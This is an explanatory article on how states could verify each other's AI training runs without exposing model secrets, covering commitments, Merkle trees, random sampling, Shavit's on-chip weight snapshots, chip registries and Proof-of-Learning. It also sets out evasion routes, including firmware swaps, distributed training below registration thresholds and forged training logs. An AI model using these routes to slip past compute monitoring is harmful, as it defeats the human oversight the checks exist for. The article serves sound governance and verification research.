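# Verifying Training Runs on Foreign Computing Clusters Without Exposing Model Secrets

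## What a verifier needs to know and what a developer needs to hide

Verifying AI training means checking from outside what a computing cluster did while it trained a model. If two rival states agree to limit how they develop AI, each will want evidence that the other is keeping to the limit, but neither will hand over its models to provide it. Inspectors under a nuclear treaty can count missiles, but inspectors of a computing cluster have much less to look at, because the same chips can train a permitted model or a forbidden one. The two runs differ at most in their code and data, as Shavit (2023) pointed out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, and these are what the cluster's owner least wants to show.

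*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the number of arithmetic operations used in a training run. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government, in *Pacing the Frontier*, to back an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. These tools are immature, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists verifying training data and computing workloads among the unsolved problems.

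### Prover and verifier

The literature borrows the terms *prover* and *verifier* from computer security. The prover operates the cluster and makes a claim about what the cluster computed. The verifier wants evidence for the claim before relying on it. Under a treaty between the United States and China, each country would be the prover for its own clusters and the verifier for the other's.

A verification scheme has to assume that both sides may act in bad faith. A prover that secretly breaks the agreement gains an advantage over a rival that keeps it. In the working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Naci Cankaya, who works on AI verification, assumes that the prover may be a government acting together with every company in its territory. An ordinary audit relies on a company's fear of its own regulator, but when the agreement is between states, the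 regulator may be helping the company cheat.

The verifier in Cankaya's draft is an equally large coalition that would like to steal the prover's models, code and data, and an inspection gives it a reason to be near them. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, observes that states withhold information for fear that others will find weak points in their industry or armed forces, and companies for fear that a competitor will learn what gives them their lead. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that in past arms control it was politically crucial to avoid inspection methods that leaked security secrets.

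The verifier also has secrets to protect. A test of whether a model knows how to make biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge, and a prover that has read the test can train its model to pass it. Harack therefore wants verification to protect both sides' secrets.

### A training run, step by step

The example throughout is Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in July 2024. It is an old model, ranked 169th of 248 on Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* page, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) gives details of the training run that most developers of comparable systems keep to themselves. Training went roughly as follows.

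1. The developer fills the model with starting weights, usually random numbers. Weights are the adjustable numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output.
2. The cluster takes a batch of training text. For most of this run a batch held 16 million tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one.
3. The model predicts each next token in the batch, and the software computes the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the predictions were.
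4. Working backwards through the model, the chips compute the gradient: for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly.
5. An optimiser, the rule for using the gradient, moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version the new weights are w − ηg, where w stands for the old weights, g for the gradient and η for a small number called the learning rate.
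6. The cluster takes the next batch and repeats the cycle.

| Running example: Llama 3.1 405B | |
|---|---|
| Weights | 405 billion |
| Training text | 15.6 trillion tokens |
| Arithmetic | about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations |
| Chips | up to 16,384 Nvidia H100s |
| Chip time | 30.84 million chip-hours, or 78 days on 16,384 chips |
| Weight updates | about 1.15 million (calculated from the batch sizes) |
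| One weight snapshot | about 810 GB (calculated at two bytes per weight) |

The chip-hours come from Meta's model card, which appears on Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page. The arithmetic figure comes from the two rows above it and a common rule of thumb of about six operations per weight per token, which gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so no single chip can hold 810 GB of weights. The software splits the weights into pieces, called shards, and spreads them over many chips. It also periodically saves all the weights to disk as a weight snapshot, or checkpoint. Developers need these snapshots themselves to restart a run after a crash, and the Llama Team counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day stretch. To resume exactly, they must also save the two running averages that the optimiser in this run keeps for every weight. At four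 bytes each, these would add another 3.2 TB.

A training run can be verified largely because the starting weights, the order of the data and the settings almost completely determine the result. Someone who has all of them can repeat part of the run and compare the results. Rounding errors can make the results differ slightly, which makes the comparison considerably harder.

### What the developer hides

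The first thing a developer needs to hide is the weights. They are the whole product of the run, and a thief who has them can skip 78 days of training. They also fit on a handful of disks. Shavit notes that others can copy a trained model undetectably and run it on far more modest hardware than its training required.

Training data, architecture (the arrangement of the model's layers) and training methods make up the recipe. The Llama Team disclosed theirs. About half the text was general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual. The peak learning rate was 8 × 10⁻⁵, and the final phase was weighted towards very high-quality data. The team ran many smaller experiments to settle such choices. A rival that reads the recipe saves the cost of those experiments and may use the ideas in its own model.

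The developer may also have no right to show anyone its customers' data, which includes the prompts, documents and replies that a cluster processes when it serves users. The layout of the site (wiring, power supply, guard posts) is of most interest to a saboteur or a military planner. Baker and colleagues rate the location and ownership of clusters as less sensitive than what the clusters compute, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

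An agreed answer can be very small compared with what the developer needs to hide. A single "pass" or "fail" carries one bit, while the weights in the running example take up about 6.5 trillion bits. If the prover can be sure that only the one bit leaves, the verifier can run quite intrusive tests. Much of the engineering in the proposed schemes goes into providing that assurance.

### Three claims to check

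What the verifier must learn depends on what the prover claims. Three claims recur in the proposals, in various wordings.

- **"This run stayed under a limit."** The limit is a number of operations. For a model of ordinary design the verifier can estimate it from the number of weights and the quantity of text, without knowing what the text contains.
- **"This model came from this code and this data."** A treaty might forbid training on code for cyberattacks, or require a particular safety procedure. The verifier then has to tie the finished weights to a particular history, which touches nearly every secret on the list.
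- **"This cluster only served finished models."** Serving, or inference, means answering queries with weights that no longer change. A state might accept a halt on new training and still want its existing models to work for its economy.

Researchers disagree about how fine-grained the claims should be. Shavit ranks total training compute first among the properties worth checking because it has tracked models' capabilities. Cankaya argues in a draft that such totals, and the split between training and serving, are too coarse to stop covert development, and calls for evidence that identifies every pass of data through a model. This finer evidence could be used to check almost any rule the parties later agree on, but it would also put far more secret material within reach of the inspection system. It therefore makes sense only if that material is very well protected.

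### True declarations and hidden work

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into checking truthfulness and checking completeness. The verifier must establish whether the cluster did the declared work as described and whether that work obeys the rules, and then whether the prover left anything out of the declaration. A scheme that does well on one of these tasks can still be useless for the other.

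A prover could declare a modest training run, supply perfect records of it, and still use the same chips at night for a second, undeclared run. The verifier would not detect the second run by repeating parts of the first, because everything would match.

Meta's figures illustrate how much undeclared computation could fit between the work a developer declares and the chip time it has available. The Llama Team reports that each chip performed about 400 trillion useful operations per second. At that rate the declared arithmetic takes about 26.4 million chip-hours, but the model card lists 30.84 million. The difference has ordinary explanations: interruptions took up some of the run's time, though less than a tenth, and the total may include later fine-tuning. Still, 4.4 million chip-hours is enough for about 6.4 × 10²⁴ operations, some twenty times the figure that Shavit lists for GPT-3, OpenAI's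 2020 model. A verifier would need those explanations in detail.

Verifying the claim about code and data mostly requires checking that the declarations are true. Verifying "only served finished models" depends almost entirely on checking that the declarations are complete, since one undeclared training job makes the claim false. Verifying the compute limit requires both. Shavit describes a prover who reports one long run as several short ones, each starting from the weights where the last one ended, so that every declared run is under the limit even though the model's total training compute is well over it.

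A developer's declarations can be incomplete because they omit work on a known cluster or because they omit a whole cluster. Finding secret clusters is a job for supply-chain tracking and intelligence services, but it matters here because, as Baker and colleagues argue, a cheat will choose whichever route is least likely to be noticed, so a verification regime is about as strong as its weakest part.

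### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

A hash function meets the verifier's need for the prover's records to stay fixed and the prover's need to keep them private. It turns a file of any size into a short string, which is 32 bytes long for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, and even the smallest change gives a completely different one. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover an unpredictable file from its hash.

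A prover can therefore keep a snapshot and give the verifier only its hash, which is called a *commitment*. If the verifier later asks to have the snapshot tested in a protected place, the prover must produce the original file, because a substitute would not match the hash.

Hashing alone does not hide short or predictable records. If the secret is a learning rate, the verifier can hash every plausible value and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to attach a long random number to the record before hashing it and to reveal that number only when opening the commitment. Weights need this less because 405 billion of them are too many to guess.

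A long run produces many records, and a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, commits to all of them with one hash. Take eight snapshots, A to H:

1. The prover hashes each snapshot, which gives eight hashes.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs (A with B, C with D, and so on) and hashes each pair, which gives four.
3. It does the same again to get two, and once more to get a single hash, the root. The verifier receives only the root.
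4. Later the verifier asks for C. The prover puts C into the agreed test environment along with three hashes: that of D, that of the pair AB, and that of the group EFGH.
5. The test program hashes C, combines the result with D's hash, then with AB's, then with EFGH's. If the outcome equals the root, C is the snapshot to which the prover committed.

The saving grows with the number of records. If Meta had kept a snapshot every 1,000 updates, it would have about 1,150 snapshots. With the optimiser's averages included, they would take up about 4.7 petabytes, or about 2% of the 240 petabytes of storage that the Llama Team describes. The root would still be 32 bytes, and opening any one snapshot would take 11 extra hashes.

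A prover can commit to an invented snapshot as easily as to a real one, so a commitment doesn't show that a record is true. But the prover can't adapt the invented snapshot afterwards. Shavit counts this as an advantage for the verifier, because the prover has to commit before it knows which tests are coming.

### How many records to check

Checking every record could cost as much as the original run, so the verifier samples. Let p be the share of records that are false. One record picked at random is true with probability 1 − p, in which case the check finds nothing. If the verifier makes k independent picks, all of them miss with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

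1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 3,200 checks when one record in a thousand is false. The probability that every check misses the false records is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4%, so the verifier finds at least one with a probability of about 96%. The total number of records doesn't affect this result. The same 3,200 checks are enough for a million records or a trillion, which is why sampling suits very large clusters. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of finding a false record takes about 3/p checks, where p is the fraction of records that are false, or 300 checks if one record in a hundred is false and 30,000 if one in ten thousand is.

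The formula holds only if the prover committed to the records before learning which ones the verifier will pick, and if the check can recognise a false record. The check may be a re-run of the sampled piece, a report from a secure enclave (a part of a chip that keeps its contents hidden from the machine's owner), or a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes a statement and reveals nothing else. If the check detects only half of the false records sampled, the 96% falls to about 80%.

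Sampling is also poor at finding rare events. The running example has 1,150 stretches between snapshots. If the verifier re-runs 115 of them, it has a better than 99% chance of catching a prover that falsified 5% of the stretches, but only a 10% chance of catching one that falsified a single stretch. Whether that matters depends on how much harm the prover could do in one stretch of 1,000 updates.

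The formula also covers only records that exist. Random sampling will never select work that the prover didn't record, no matter how many samples the verifier takes.

### A cheat who cannot afford exposure

A 10% or even a 96% chance of detection would be a poor result in ordinary computer security, where the defender tries to stop every attack. The case for random checks assumes an opponent who is willing to cheat but does not want to be found out. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) describes such opponents in business, politics and diplomacy, and calls them covert adversaries. According to the paper, cryptographers had mostly designed for two other kinds of opponent: one who follows the rules but studies every message for clues, and one who will do anything at all, against whom protection was inefficient.

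Under their definition, a protocol has a deterrence factor ε, between 0 and 1, if honest parties detect any cheating strategy with probability at least ε × s, where s is the probability that the strategy could succeed. If ε is one half, a strategy that would otherwise certainly work has at least a 50% chance of being detected. Such a protocol makes cheating risky, but some attempts will still succeed.

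Shavit described the prover as a covert adversary in 2023, and Cankaya's draft builds a system on that idea. Such an adversary has no reason to cheat once the probability of detection, multiplied by the loss from exposure, exceeds the expected gain. If a government expects to lose five times as much from exposure as it would gain from a secret run, a detection probability just above 20% is enough to deter it. Detection also becomes more likely as checks are repeated. If each monthly check independently has a 20% chance of catching an ongoing violation, the chance of catching it within a year is 93%. The verifier can therefore rely on many imperfect checks, because a violator must evade all of them every time.

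How well this carries over to AI depends on what a cheat keeps after being caught. Aumann and Lindell consider a protocol stronger if a cheat who is caught learns nothing, and remark that a bank robber is less deterred if he can keep the money. A state that finishes a forbidden training run keeps the model even if inspectors later report the violation. If its leaders expect the model to be decisive, they may accept being exposed. Detection therefore has to come early, and Shavit suggests setting the alarm at a fraction of the true limit. The argument is weaker still for deterring a verifier from spying. Detecting a theft of weights doesn't undo it, so a prover will want safeguards that prevent leaks outright, even if it would probably detect one.

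The weakest point is probably that a failed hash check doesn't reveal its own cause, which may be a forged file, a faulty memory chip or a mistake in the checking software. Detection will deter little if the prover can always blame a malfunction, and the agreement will not last long if the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation. Cankaya's draft cites the mistaken intelligence on Iraqi weapons as a warning. It proposes long testing beforehand to learn what honest failures look like, and a procedure fixed in advance under which each unexplained mismatch leads to deeper disclosure until the two sides can settle the cause. This procedure would be used regularly. If just one honest record in a thousand failed its check by accident, a round of 3,200 checks would produce about three failures at a compliant site.

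## Weight snapshots recorded by the chips, as Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023

Random checks cannot uncover a forbidden run that the prover has left out of its records. Shavit, then at Harvard University, therefore proposed that the chips make some of the records themselves. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, and the developer would have to explain every fingerprint that inspectors found. Many later proposals include parts of this design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists it among mechanisms that are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

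### How the scheme works

1. At random moments the firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, pauses the chip and copies the part of its memory that holds weights. In a large run this is one shard of the model, which Shavit calls ω. The copy goes into the prover's own storage.
2. The firmware hashes ω and puts the hash where the prover cannot change it. This may be memory on the chip that only the firmware can write to, or a server that the verifier trusts. If it is a server, the chip signs the hash and stops working until the server acknowledges it.
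3. The developer keeps a training log of every run. It consists of M (the settings, code and random seed), D (the batches of data in order) and W (full weight snapshots saved along the way).
4. From time to time the prover sends the verifier its chips' fingerprints and, for each one, a hashed version of the log that accounts for it.
5. The verifier draws chips at random from a directory of everything the prover owns. An inspector checks each chip's serial number, reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering. A prover that doesn't want inspectors in its data centre can take out the storage drives and send the servers to a neutral site.
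6. The verifier picks stretches of the logs to re-run. The prover brings the original files to a trusted cluster, a set of isolated machines that both sides accept, and the cluster confirms that the files match the hashes. It then loads a snapshot Wᵢ, repeats k updates with the logged data and settings, and compares the result with the shard that the chip recorded.
7. If the log passes, the cluster runs the agreed tests on it, such as a count of operations or a search for banned data.

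The chips must take snapshots at random times because a prover that knew the schedule would load a harmless model just before each one. A single shard is enough to identify a run. Even if a shard had only a million weights, each rounded to one bit, there would be 2^1,000,000 possible shards, so an unrelated run has practically no chance of producing the same one. To explain a fingerprint from a forbidden run, the prover must hand over the true log or forge one. It must also explain fingerprints from small, permitted runs, since a shard alone doesn't show how large its run was.

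The cluster makes two comparisons because a rounding error in a single weight would change the hash. It first hashes the prover's copy of ω and checks that the hash exactly matches the chip's fingerprint. It then measures the distance between ω and the shard that the re-run produced, and accepts any distance below a small tolerance ε.

The overhead depends on how often the chips and the developer save snapshots. Shavit assumes that each chip takes one every ten days on average. With 16,384 chips, as in the running example, that is one snapshot somewhere in the cluster every 53 seconds. Chips in a training run wait for one another, so if each snapshot paused all of them for a second, the run would lose about 2% of its time. Re-running training to check a fingerprint takes more chip time than recording one. One update in Meta's run took about 27 chip-hours. If the developer saved a full snapshot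 every 1,000 updates, a fingerprint would fall on average 500 updates after the last one, and checking it would take 13,400 chip-hours, or 13 hours on a thousand chips. Saving every 100 updates would cut the checking time to a tenth, but the snapshots would fill 47 petabytes, a fifth of the storage that Meta describes.

### How many chips to inspect

Let H be the treaty's limit on operations. A snapshot taken before a run reaches H doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there. A run that goes just past H leaves few snapshots that would prove one. Shavit therefore promises detection only for runs of at least 2H operations, and calculates the chance of finding a snapshot taken between H and 2H.

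For the running example, suppose the limit is 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, half of what Meta used. The forbidden half of the run then lasts 39 days. Suppose also that the prover's country has a million chips, each as fast as an H100.

| Symbol | Meaning | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| H | limit on operations | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| a | operations per chip per day, at full speed | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ |
| T | days the forbidden stage lasts | 39 |
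| C | chips the prover owns | 1,000,000 |
| f | snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| Tₘ | days between rounds of inspection | 39 |
| p | desired probability of detection | 0.9 |
| s | chips to inspect in each round | 416 |

The formula is

s ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ))) × Tₘ / T.

H/aT is the smallest number of chips that could do the forbidden work in time. Here it is 5,639, and dividing it by C gives their share of the stock, 0.56%. The factor with the exponential is the chance that a chip has taken at least one snapshot in 39 days, which is 98%. A chip picked at random therefore has a 0.55% chance of holding incriminating evidence. The rest of the calculation is the same as for sampling records, and there is a 10% chance that none of 416 chips picked holds such evidence. The last factor, Tₘ/T, spreads the inspections over several rounds if the run is long. It equals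 1 here.

That comes to about 3,900 inspections a year. Shavit assumes that one inspector can inspect at least 1,000 chips a year, so four inspectors would be enough. The formula also overestimates the inspections needed, because real training never reaches a chip's full speed and so takes more chips than the formula assumes. Meta needed 16,384 chips where the formula assumes 5,639, and with 16,384 chips, 143 inspections per round would be enough.

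The sample grows in proportion to the stock of chips and shrinks in proportion to the size of the forbidden run. With the other figures unchanged:

| Limit H | Fewest chips needed | Inspections per round | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 5,639 | 416 | 3,900 |
| 10²⁴ | 297 | 7,918 | 74,000 |
| 10²³ | 30 | 79,190 | 741,000 |

The coalition treaty mentioned above would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and fine-tuning above 10²³. Inspectors could probably enforce the training limit by this method, but for fine-tuning they would have to examine the equivalent of three quarters of the chip stock every year. They would also have to examine more chips if chips were faster, because a forbidden run would then need fewer of them.

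Stretching a run over more time barely helps a prover avoid detection. If the prover uses a tenth of the chips for ten times as long, each inspection is a tenth as likely to hit one of them, but the run lasts through ten rounds of inspection. In the running example, the chance of detection stays at 90%. Shavit found that stretching a run up to a hundredfold lowers that chance by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely, because the total number of snapshots stays the same but more chips hold one. With ten times the chips for 3.9 days, detection is almost certain.

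Companies could also pool their chips so that each contributes only a few, and a government could order them to. To counter this, inspectors would sample chips from the whole country, or the whole world, as one stock. Shavit estimated that catching runs of 10²⁵ operations among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI figures that put the world's current stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If they were all as fast as Shavit assumed, checking them would take twice as many inspectors as he estimated.

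### Firmware that keeps recording

The calculation assumes that every chip records all the time. Shavit accepts that a prover with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, and relies on inspectors to notice the damage. To hide the forbidden half of the running example, the prover would have to tamper with at least 5,639 chips, and 416 inspections would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of them. If inspectors recognised tampering only half the time, the chance of detection would fall to 69%.

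Changing a chip's software may leave no damage. The prover could train with old firmware that keeps no records, then install the approved version shortly before an inspection. Chips would therefore have to refuse old versions and report early which version they are running. Baker and colleagues suggest a hardware counter that advances whenever the chip runs without approved firmware. They also suggest querying chips at random times, but this may be impossible in a data centre with no outside connection. None of these measures helps if the chipmaker and the prover have worked together to build in a way to switch off the recording, which is a realistic worry when the prover is a state.

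Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rated the feasibility of on-chip weight logging as medium and estimated that it would take one to five years to develop. They gave the mutually trusted data centre the same rating and estimated one to six years. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take four years after development to become widespread enough. These two assumptions are at least as plausible as they were in 2023, but nobody has met them yet.

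### A complete list of chips

Inspectors can only select chips that are on the list. Shavit proposed compiling it at the factories and tracking each chip to its owner. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make suitable chips. Chips sold earlier would be hard to trace, and many would lack the necessary security features. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. They estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, which is many times the number needed for Meta's run.

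Smuggling is extensive enough to undermine US export controls, according to *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to track advanced chips. Nvidia's industry association called the requirement "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia privately told Congressman Bill Foster that it could be done, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A tracking system under US control would do little for China, which would need an equally reliable list of American chips.

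The list also has deliberate gaps. Shavit would exempt some chips for teaching, small experiments and scientific work such as climate modelling, because firmware can't reliably tell such work from AI training. If 1% of a million chips were exempt, those 10,000 chips could do the forbidden half of the running example in 64 days at the speed Meta achieved.

Distributed training has made such exemptions much more dangerous since 2023. Shavit knew that developers might one day train over slow connections, but he expected this to make training much slower. In the DiLoCo family of methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of updates, and the sites then exchange compressed changes and average them. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated an evader who keeps every site below the computing power of 16 H100s, the point at which the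 coalition treaty would require registration. To match the number of operations in Meta's run, the evader would need 625 sites, each with 50 older A100 chips and an ordinary internet connection. The hardware would cost $441 million, and training would take about two years. The model would be only about as good as one trained in a single cluster with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

That result is an extrapolation, since the largest published run of this kind used about an eightieth as much computation. The estimate for smaller runs is much closer to what developers have already done. It has two sites with 16 H100s each, at a cost of $1.6 million, exceeding 10²⁴ operations. Spreading a run across sites lets an evader use only unlisted chips, though any listed chips would still record fingerprints wherever they were. Of the scheme's assumptions, the one that has weakened most is that the list of chips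 is complete. Rahman's main remedies are to track individual chips and to require registration of small clusters with a lot of memory.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives the example of a violator who splits the work differently, doing forbidden research on small secret clusters and the large training run on the monitored ones. The snapshots would capture that run, but the verifier would have to recognise the forbidden method in the log to notice the violation.

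### Weights that the firmware can find

The firmware needs the location of the weights in memory, which varies between programs. If the prover declares the location, it can keep a harmless model there and train the forbidden one elsewhere in the same memory. Shavit suggests recording the compiled program with each snapshot so that the verifier can later work out where the program kept its weights. A stricter option is to let chips run only programs approved by a server that the verifier trusts. Under either option, the prover's code also needs protection. Baker and colleagues still list identifying disguised weights and data as an open problem. Copying the entire memory would avoid the need to locate the weights, but the prover would then have to account for up to 80 GB per chip, much of it intermediate results that exist for a fraction of a second.

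Newer training methods make the snapshots harder to interpret. In the 2023 design, a run has a single sequence of weights, and every shard is part of it. With DiLoCo, the copies drift apart between averagings, so Rahman's 625 sites would hold 625 slightly different models. A verifier can still use a log to account for them if it records which data went to which site. In a 2026 variant called Decoupled DiLoCo, the software averages as soon as enough sites have responded, so the log must also record which sites those were, or a correct re-run would produce different weights.

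Most set-ups in Rahman's simulation compute with 8-bit numbers, whereas the running example assumes 16-bit numbers. Software that mixes number formats may keep a coarse copy of the weights for the arithmetic and a finer copy for the updates. Many fine copies round to the same coarse one, so a fingerprint of the coarse copy probably commits the prover less firmly to one training history. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking outsourced training, also lists mixed formats among the obstacles to exact re-runs. These problems look more manageable than an incomplete list, because a treaty could prescribe how developers store weights and keep logs.

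### What the verifier sees, and whom each side must trust

In the procedure in Shavit's appendix, the verifier receives hashes of the chips' shards, of the settings, of every full snapshot and of every piece of training data in order. It never receives the weights, text, settings or code themselves. The trusted cluster reports "passed" or "failed" and the answers to the agreed tests. Inspections also give the verifier serial numbers and, if inspectors visit, a view of the site.

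The prover may also have to disclose the distance between pairs of snapshots, to help the verifier choose which stretches to re-run. This distance, written ‖Wᵢ − Wⱼ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences over all the weights. Shavit considers zero-knowledge proofs too slow for re-running training, but suggests them for showing that a stated distance is correct. In the running example, with a snapshot every 1,000 updates, there would be about 1,150 distances between neighbouring snapshots. Nobody could rebuild a model from these distances, but they tend to rise and fall with the learning rate, so a rival could probably infer the learning rate schedule and perhaps when the final training phase began.

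The data hashes could reveal more. A rival could hash public web pages and look for matches, and repeated hashes would show which texts the developer used more than once. The developer can prevent both by including a fresh random number in each hash, as for other predictable records.

The verifier has to trust the chipmaker's firmware and signing keys, the directory of chips, its inspectors' ability to spot tampering, and the results from the trusted cluster. It also needs tests that a forged log would fail. The prover has to trust that only the agreed answers leave the cluster. It also has to trust the firmware, which reads the unprotected weights on every chip. If the chips report to an outside server, the prover depends on whoever runs that server, because a chip that gets no acknowledgement stops working.

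## Training logs as proof, and why they can be forged

Shavit's scheme needs tests that a forged training log would fail. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) had already looked for such tests in *Proof-of-Learning*, but their purpose was to help a company prove that it had trained a model that someone else had stolen. The thief would have the finished weights, but only the company would have the records of the training that produced them.

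### How Proof-of-Learning works

During training, the prover saves a weight snapshot every k updates. It also logs which data went into each batch, a hash of that data, and the settings, such as the architecture and learning rate. It encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a timestamp so that nobody else can claim to have had it first.

1. It checks the starting weights. If the prover declares them random, a statistical test compares them with the declared random distribution. If training started from an existing model, the prover has to supply that model's log as well.
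2. For each epoch, or pass through the data, it measures the distance between each snapshot and the next, and selects the Q largest changes.
3. It loads the snapshot before each selected change, repeats the k updates with the logged data and settings, and obtains weights W′.
4. It accepts the log if every W′ is close enough to the snapshot W that the prover recorded, that is, if d(W′, W) ≤ δ.

The threshold δ allows for rounding errors. It has to be larger than any error from an honest re-run and smaller than the distance between two unrelated models of the same design. Jia and colleagues measured this error and distance on small image classifiers that they trained for 200 epochs on 50,000 pictures. When they repeated one update at a time, the error was about a thousandth of the distance between unrelated models. When they repeated one classifier's whole training run, the error grew to 96%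 of that distance. A verifier therefore has to check a log in short pieces.

The verifier re-runs the largest changes because a log that joins the start of one run to the end of another has a large jump where the two runs meet. Each epoch in these experiments had 390 updates, so a verifier that re-ran one random update per epoch would have had a 1 in 390 chance of checking the jump, while one that re-ran the largest update would have found it immediately.

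### Why forging a log looked expensive

A thief who knows the final weights could try to work backwards from them. To undo each update, the thief would have to find earlier weights v that one training step turns into the known weights w, which means solving v − η∇L(v) = w, where ∇L(v) is the gradient at v. No formula gives v, so the thief has to guess it, compute the gradient there and improve the guess. Each guess takes at least as much computation as one training update, so going back through the whole run takes at least as much as training did. The weights reached at the start of the run must also look random, and they did not when Jia and colleagues tried this.

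The thief could also train forwards from a fresh start and steer towards the stolen weights. But that takes a special training rule, which would be visible in the logged settings.

This argument shows that two particular routes require a lot of computation. Jia and colleagues had no proof of this even for the backward route and called it a conjecture. They also mostly considered how hard it is to reconstruct a genuine chain of updates, but a forger only needs a chain that the verifier will accept.

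### The assumptions that failed

Within months, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, produced logs that passed the checks and took significantly less computation than honest training. Their method required that the forger could alter the training data, which Jia and colleagues had allowed. Their attack disproved the assumption that nobody could find data to fit a chosen set of snapshots without a lot of computation.

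*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) shares several authors with the original proof-of-learning paper. Fang and colleagues could not get one of Zhang's methods to work, and found that another worked only if the snapshots were far apart and the threshold was loose. The verifier chooses both, so it could have prevented that forgery. But they then found forgeries that took much less computation and worked under a wide range of settings. They traced these forgeries to two further assumptions.

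- **One threshold suits the whole run.** Rounding errors vary during training, so a fixed δ that never rejects an honest update is too loose for others.
- **The largest changes represent the rest.** The prover has some control over how large its updates are, so a prover that knows the selection rule can influence what the verifier checks.

Both have partial remedies. Let g be the update the prover logged and g′ the update the re-run produced. Fang and colleagues propose accepting the logged update only if ‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖). The permitted error then shrinks with the update, and the two updates must point in similar directions. With α = 1, this rule stopped every forgery known at the time. If the verifier chooses which updates to re-run at random, the prover can't influence the choice, but the verifier would usually miss a single seam. A verifier probably has to re-run both random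 updates and the largest ones.

It is still unknown whether someone with the finished weights can construct a fully valid log using less computation than training took. Fang and colleagues tried and failed, but they conclude that security cannot be formally proved until the theory of optimisation improves. Reuel and colleagues list a forgery-resistant training log among their open problems.

Even a secure version of Proof-of-Learning would be poorly suited to verifying a treaty. It is meant to stop forgers who want to use less compute than the original training did, but a state hiding a forbidden model might be willing to use more. It also shows that the prover did *at least* the logged amount of training, while a treaty limit requires evidence that the prover did *no more* than that.

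### Testing what a model remembers

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a stricter problem. A prover trains on a dataset D\* and obtains weights W\*, then declares a dataset D, which may be false. A sound protocol accepts an honest prover with probability at least 1 − δ₁ and rejects any false dataset that the prover could construct with any feasible amount of effort with probability at least 1 − δ₂, where δ₁ and δ₂ are both far below one half. To do this, the verifier has to establish that the snapshots came from the logged data and that the prover could not have found a second dataset that leads to the same weights.

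For the first task, Choi and colleagues use an effect that they believe nobody had documented before. For a piece of text d and a snapshot W, they define

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d.

A high value of M means the model predicts d better than text it has never seen. M rises sharply at the first snapshot after the model trains on d, then fades. A verifier can sample 1% of the text from each stretch of the log and check whether M rises at the right snapshot. The verifier only has to run the model forwards, which takes about a third of the arithmetic of training on the same text.

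The same measurement limits how much of the logged text the prover can have skipped. Between two snapshots, M rises by less than some threshold for a tenth of the held-out texts. If the model trained on everything logged for that stretch, far fewer than a tenth of the logged texts should fall below this threshold. Skipped texts behave like held-out ones, so a tenth of them would fall below it. If 2% of the logged texts do, the prover can have skipped at most 20% of them, because a tenth of any larger share would be more than 2%.

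For the second task, the developer has to give up its choice of starting weights and data order. It hashes every piece of data, joins the hashes to a random number, and hashes the result:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r).

Here H is the hash function, ∘ means joining, and r is the random number. A public random generator turns the seed s into the starting weights and the order of the data. If a forger alters one letter of the data to make it fit certain weights, the starting weights and the order change, and so do all the weights that follow. To check that the developer used the prescribed order, the verifier compares the rise in M for each text in a stretch of training with the median rise for the training data as a whole. If the order is false, about half of the texts should exceed the median, and the chance that 70 or more out of 100 do is about 1 in 25,000.

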